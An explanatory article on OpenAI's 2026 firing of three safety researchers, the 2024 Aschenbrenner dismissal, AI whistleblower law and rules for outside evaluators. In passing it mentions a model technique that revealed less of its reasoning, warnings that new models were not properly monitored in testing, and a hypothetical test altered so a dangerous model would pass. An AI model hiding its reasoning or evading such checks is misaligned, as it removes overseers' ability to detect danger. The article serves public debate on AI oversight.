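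On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

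All three deny leaking to The Information or sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Greenblatt, who now works for METR, denies being the source of any leak to the site.

### What each side has said

The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October. According to the Associated Press (2026), the letter said Balesni had kept his managers informed and had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". Korbak wrote separately that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

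| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said publicly on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | This was part of his job, and nobody told him which messages were wrong | It hadn't approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the firings |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission and shared no company secrets | The same |
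| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

In a 9 October reply, which Financial Express reproduces, OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

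OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or what the further breach was, and the researchers say they never got a written explanation. They haven't published their messages with Greenblatt, some of which may no longer exist. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI fired the researchers for a serious leak, for careless habits that many colleagues shared, or for their views.

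The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI says the researchers broke its policies, while their letter says they followed its norms "as they stood at the time". Both could be true if OpenAI had a written rule that staff routinely ignored. The letter also says OpenAI was developing procedures during the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak may have had no settled rule to follow.

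The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak called them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they protect conversations if someone steals a phone. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that a researcher leaked something. If 80% of leakers use disappearing messages and 40% of innocent colleagues do too, finding that the researcher uses them raises that chance to just under 10%. But disappearing messages also remove the record that could have shown whether Korbak and Balesni kept to what OpenAI had approved. A company can reasonably require staff to keep their messages with an evaluator, provided it tells them beforehand.

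On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, why this justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November, though such a letter can't force a company to answer.

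### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the company's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI more capable than themselves.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He said OpenAI found the document by going through his communications, and that it also objected to his discussing AI policy with a think tank and a friend. He believes OpenAI really fired him for taking concerns about the company's security to its board. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that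 his concerns hadn't led to his departure.

In *OpenAI #8*, a commentary that is very critical of the company, Mowshowitz concluded that the leaking claim was at best a pretext if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete. That is a big if, because OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner. But he did describe a specific document that OpenAI could have argued about. In 2026 OpenAI gave the public much less to examine. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz suggests that the company may have said less partly because explaining its reason to Aschenbrenner had made it look worse.

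These cases don't prove that OpenAI targets people who care about safety. Safety staff talk to outside safety researchers more than most employees do, so even a fair rule against unapproved sharing would catch more of them. The researchers' suspicion would be much more convincing if it turned out that OpenAI kept product engineers who had used disappearing messages with outsiders and shared similar information.

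### What the law protects

Four sets of rules matter most here, and each protects only certain disclosures.

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), a person isn't criminally or civilly liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. This immunity doesn't stop the employer from firing the person. It also requires suspected lawbreaking, and a company can do many dangerous things with AI that no law forbids.

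**California's SB 53**, which took effect in January 2026, partly fills both gaps. It bans developers of the most capable models from retaliating against employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. But SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A billing-system engineer who discovered the same danger would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which covers suspected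 lawbreaking.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. An employer that punishes someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason. An employee in San Francisco would probably find these rules hard to use.

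Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the committee that handles labour law. As introduced, it would protect staff and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their managers about a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if no one has broken a law. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let foreigners steal AI technology. Aschenbrenner's complaint to the board may have been a report of this kind.

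### Three invented disclosures

Priya, a safety tester in San Francisco, discovers that someone at her company altered a test so that a dangerous model would pass. Her report describes the model's secret architecture, because the problem can't be understood without it. She could give the report to any of three people.

| Recipient | Could the company sue her over the secret? | Could the company fire her? |
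|---|---|---|
| An official in the state attorney general's office | No, if she reports in confidence and only because she suspects lawbreaking | Not for this, if she meets SB 53's conditions |
| An evaluator whom the company has hired | Yes, unless the company allowed her to share this information | Probably, because SB 53 doesn't list evaluators |
| A journalist | Yes | Probably |

An employee who goes to a journalist with a safety concern has more to fear from a civil suit than from a charge of trade secret theft, because she doesn't intend anyone to gain economically. In an EU country, the same disclosure might be lawful if she had already reported a breach of the AI Act to the authorities and they had done nothing.

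Oddly, Priya can safely give the full report to an official, who may not understand it, but takes a risk if she gives even part of it to a specialist evaluator who would. She could reduce the risk by first showing the report to a lawyer, which the immunity also covers if she suspects lawbreaking.

Korbak's and Balesni's contacts with Greenblatt most resemble the disclosure to an evaluator, so these laws would do little to protect them. Their objections inside OpenAI might be a better basis for a claim, because SB 53 covers reports to managers. They would have to show that they reasonably believed a specific and substantial danger existed, which could be difficult if they were worried about designs that hadn't been fully built. They would also have to show that their objections contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them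 anyway, and a court could examine the breach of trust that OpenAI hasn't explained publicly.

### Does strict enforcement silence staff?

Korbak, one of the fired researchers, told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Wang, another of those fired, worries that staff will be too frightened to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in making these claims, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff. But frightened employees would be unlikely to speak publicly, so silence from staff doesn't show that they feel free to raise concerns.

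Even a small increase in fear could make a serious flaw more likely to go unreported. Suppose 20 people know about the flaw, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 12%. If a colleague's dismissal halves each person's chance of reporting to 5%, the chance that nobody reports it rises to about 36%. If each person's chance falls to 2%, the chance that nobody reports it is about 67%.

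Staff also need a way to be heard when managers dismiss a warning. The House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, says that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees told executives the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The letter says executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. An outside evaluator might have taken the same warning more seriously.

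There are also strong reasons not to let staff decide for themselves what to share without approval. Suppose 200 researchers each decide once a month whether they can tell an outsider something, and they are right 99% of the time. Together they would make 24 mistakes a year. Some of these could be harmful, because a researcher who removes the details that look sensitive may not realise how much a specialist could work out from the rest. And if a company accepted good intentions as a complete defence, anyone it caught, including a spy, would have a reason to claim they were acting for safety.

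Deciding whether to share a model's architecture is especially difficult. Anthropic gives METR's staff much the same access as its own employees, but excludes model architecture because it thinks the risk of a leak is high. However, someone checking whether people can still follow a model's reasoning may need to understand its architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this conflict has led to redactions and to disputes between evaluators and AI companies, but quotes no solution.

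Companies are right to insist on approval for sharing secrets, but this rule is fair to staff only if they can get an answer quickly and the penalty depends on what they shared. A company can easily defend firing someone who knowingly gave a rival's friend the design of an unreleased model. The same penalty is much harder to defend for someone who used the wrong app with an approved contact, especially if the company had never objected to the app before.

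### Written rules for evaluators

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Both sides should want clear rules, because they protect honest employees and make it easier to discipline anyone who ignores them.

Companies have since agreed more detailed terms with evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says it uses evaluators because some safety information is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to make public. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's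 promise of employee-level access.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six, with office space and company hardware | Six, for four months |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones, which METR may question publicly | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| What staff say | Staff should share information, apart from excluded categories such as architecture | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

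Apollo's terms stop it from publishing rumours, but could discourage staff from being frank. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something that only three people know, the company may be able to guess who mentioned it. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim, which at least makes the claim harder to suppress. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help if the developers also promised not to try to identify who said what.

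These agreements cover what evaluators may see and publish. Employees need something simpler, which could fit on one page:

- the names of the evaluators they may talk to, and about which projects
- the subjects they may not discuss, with examples
- the apps they may use, and how long they must keep messages
- a person who can approve anything doubtful within one working day and will record the answer

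With a page like this, Korbak would have known whether he could use Signal. Balesni would have had a written record of what OpenAI allowed him to send. OpenAI could then have compared his messages with the approval, instead of arguing about norms afterwards.

### Independent review and protected channels

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. There can be good reasons for this, since a full explanation of a dismissal might reveal the secret the company was trying to protect, or invite a lawsuit. An independent reviewer, such as a retired judge, could examine the evidence in confidence and publish only a short conclusion on whether it supported the company's stated reason and whether the company had treated similar conduct by other staff the same way. The reviewer should have no other business with the company and should also hear from the employee. A review is most useful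 before the dismissal takes effect. The company could suspend the employee's access in the meantime, so waiting two weeks for a decision needn't put its secrets at risk.

Companies also need channels that staff trust. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith and expects them to use the channels it lists. It also takes anonymous reports by phone and online, and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies, including the California attorney general. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that campaigns for better protections, called an earlier version of the policy the most comprehensive public commitment of its kind from a frontier AI company. At that time, Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its safety commitments, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policies.

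A company could add its contracted evaluators to the list of protected channels, so that an employee who told METR about a danger would have the same protection as one who told her manager. Staff would then have somewhere to take a concern that their managers had rejected. The company could still exclude a few categories of secrets, as Anthropic does.

OpenAI's security team is one of the departments that handle reports of possible violations, and it also investigates leaks. An employee might reasonably hesitate to send a complaint to the people who could later ask to see her phone. She should be able to report to someone else instead, such as a board member or an outside law firm. An investigator searching her phone for evidence of a leak might also come across messages to a regulator or her own lawyer. An outside lawyer could look through the phone first and pass on only the messages that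 concern the suspected leak.
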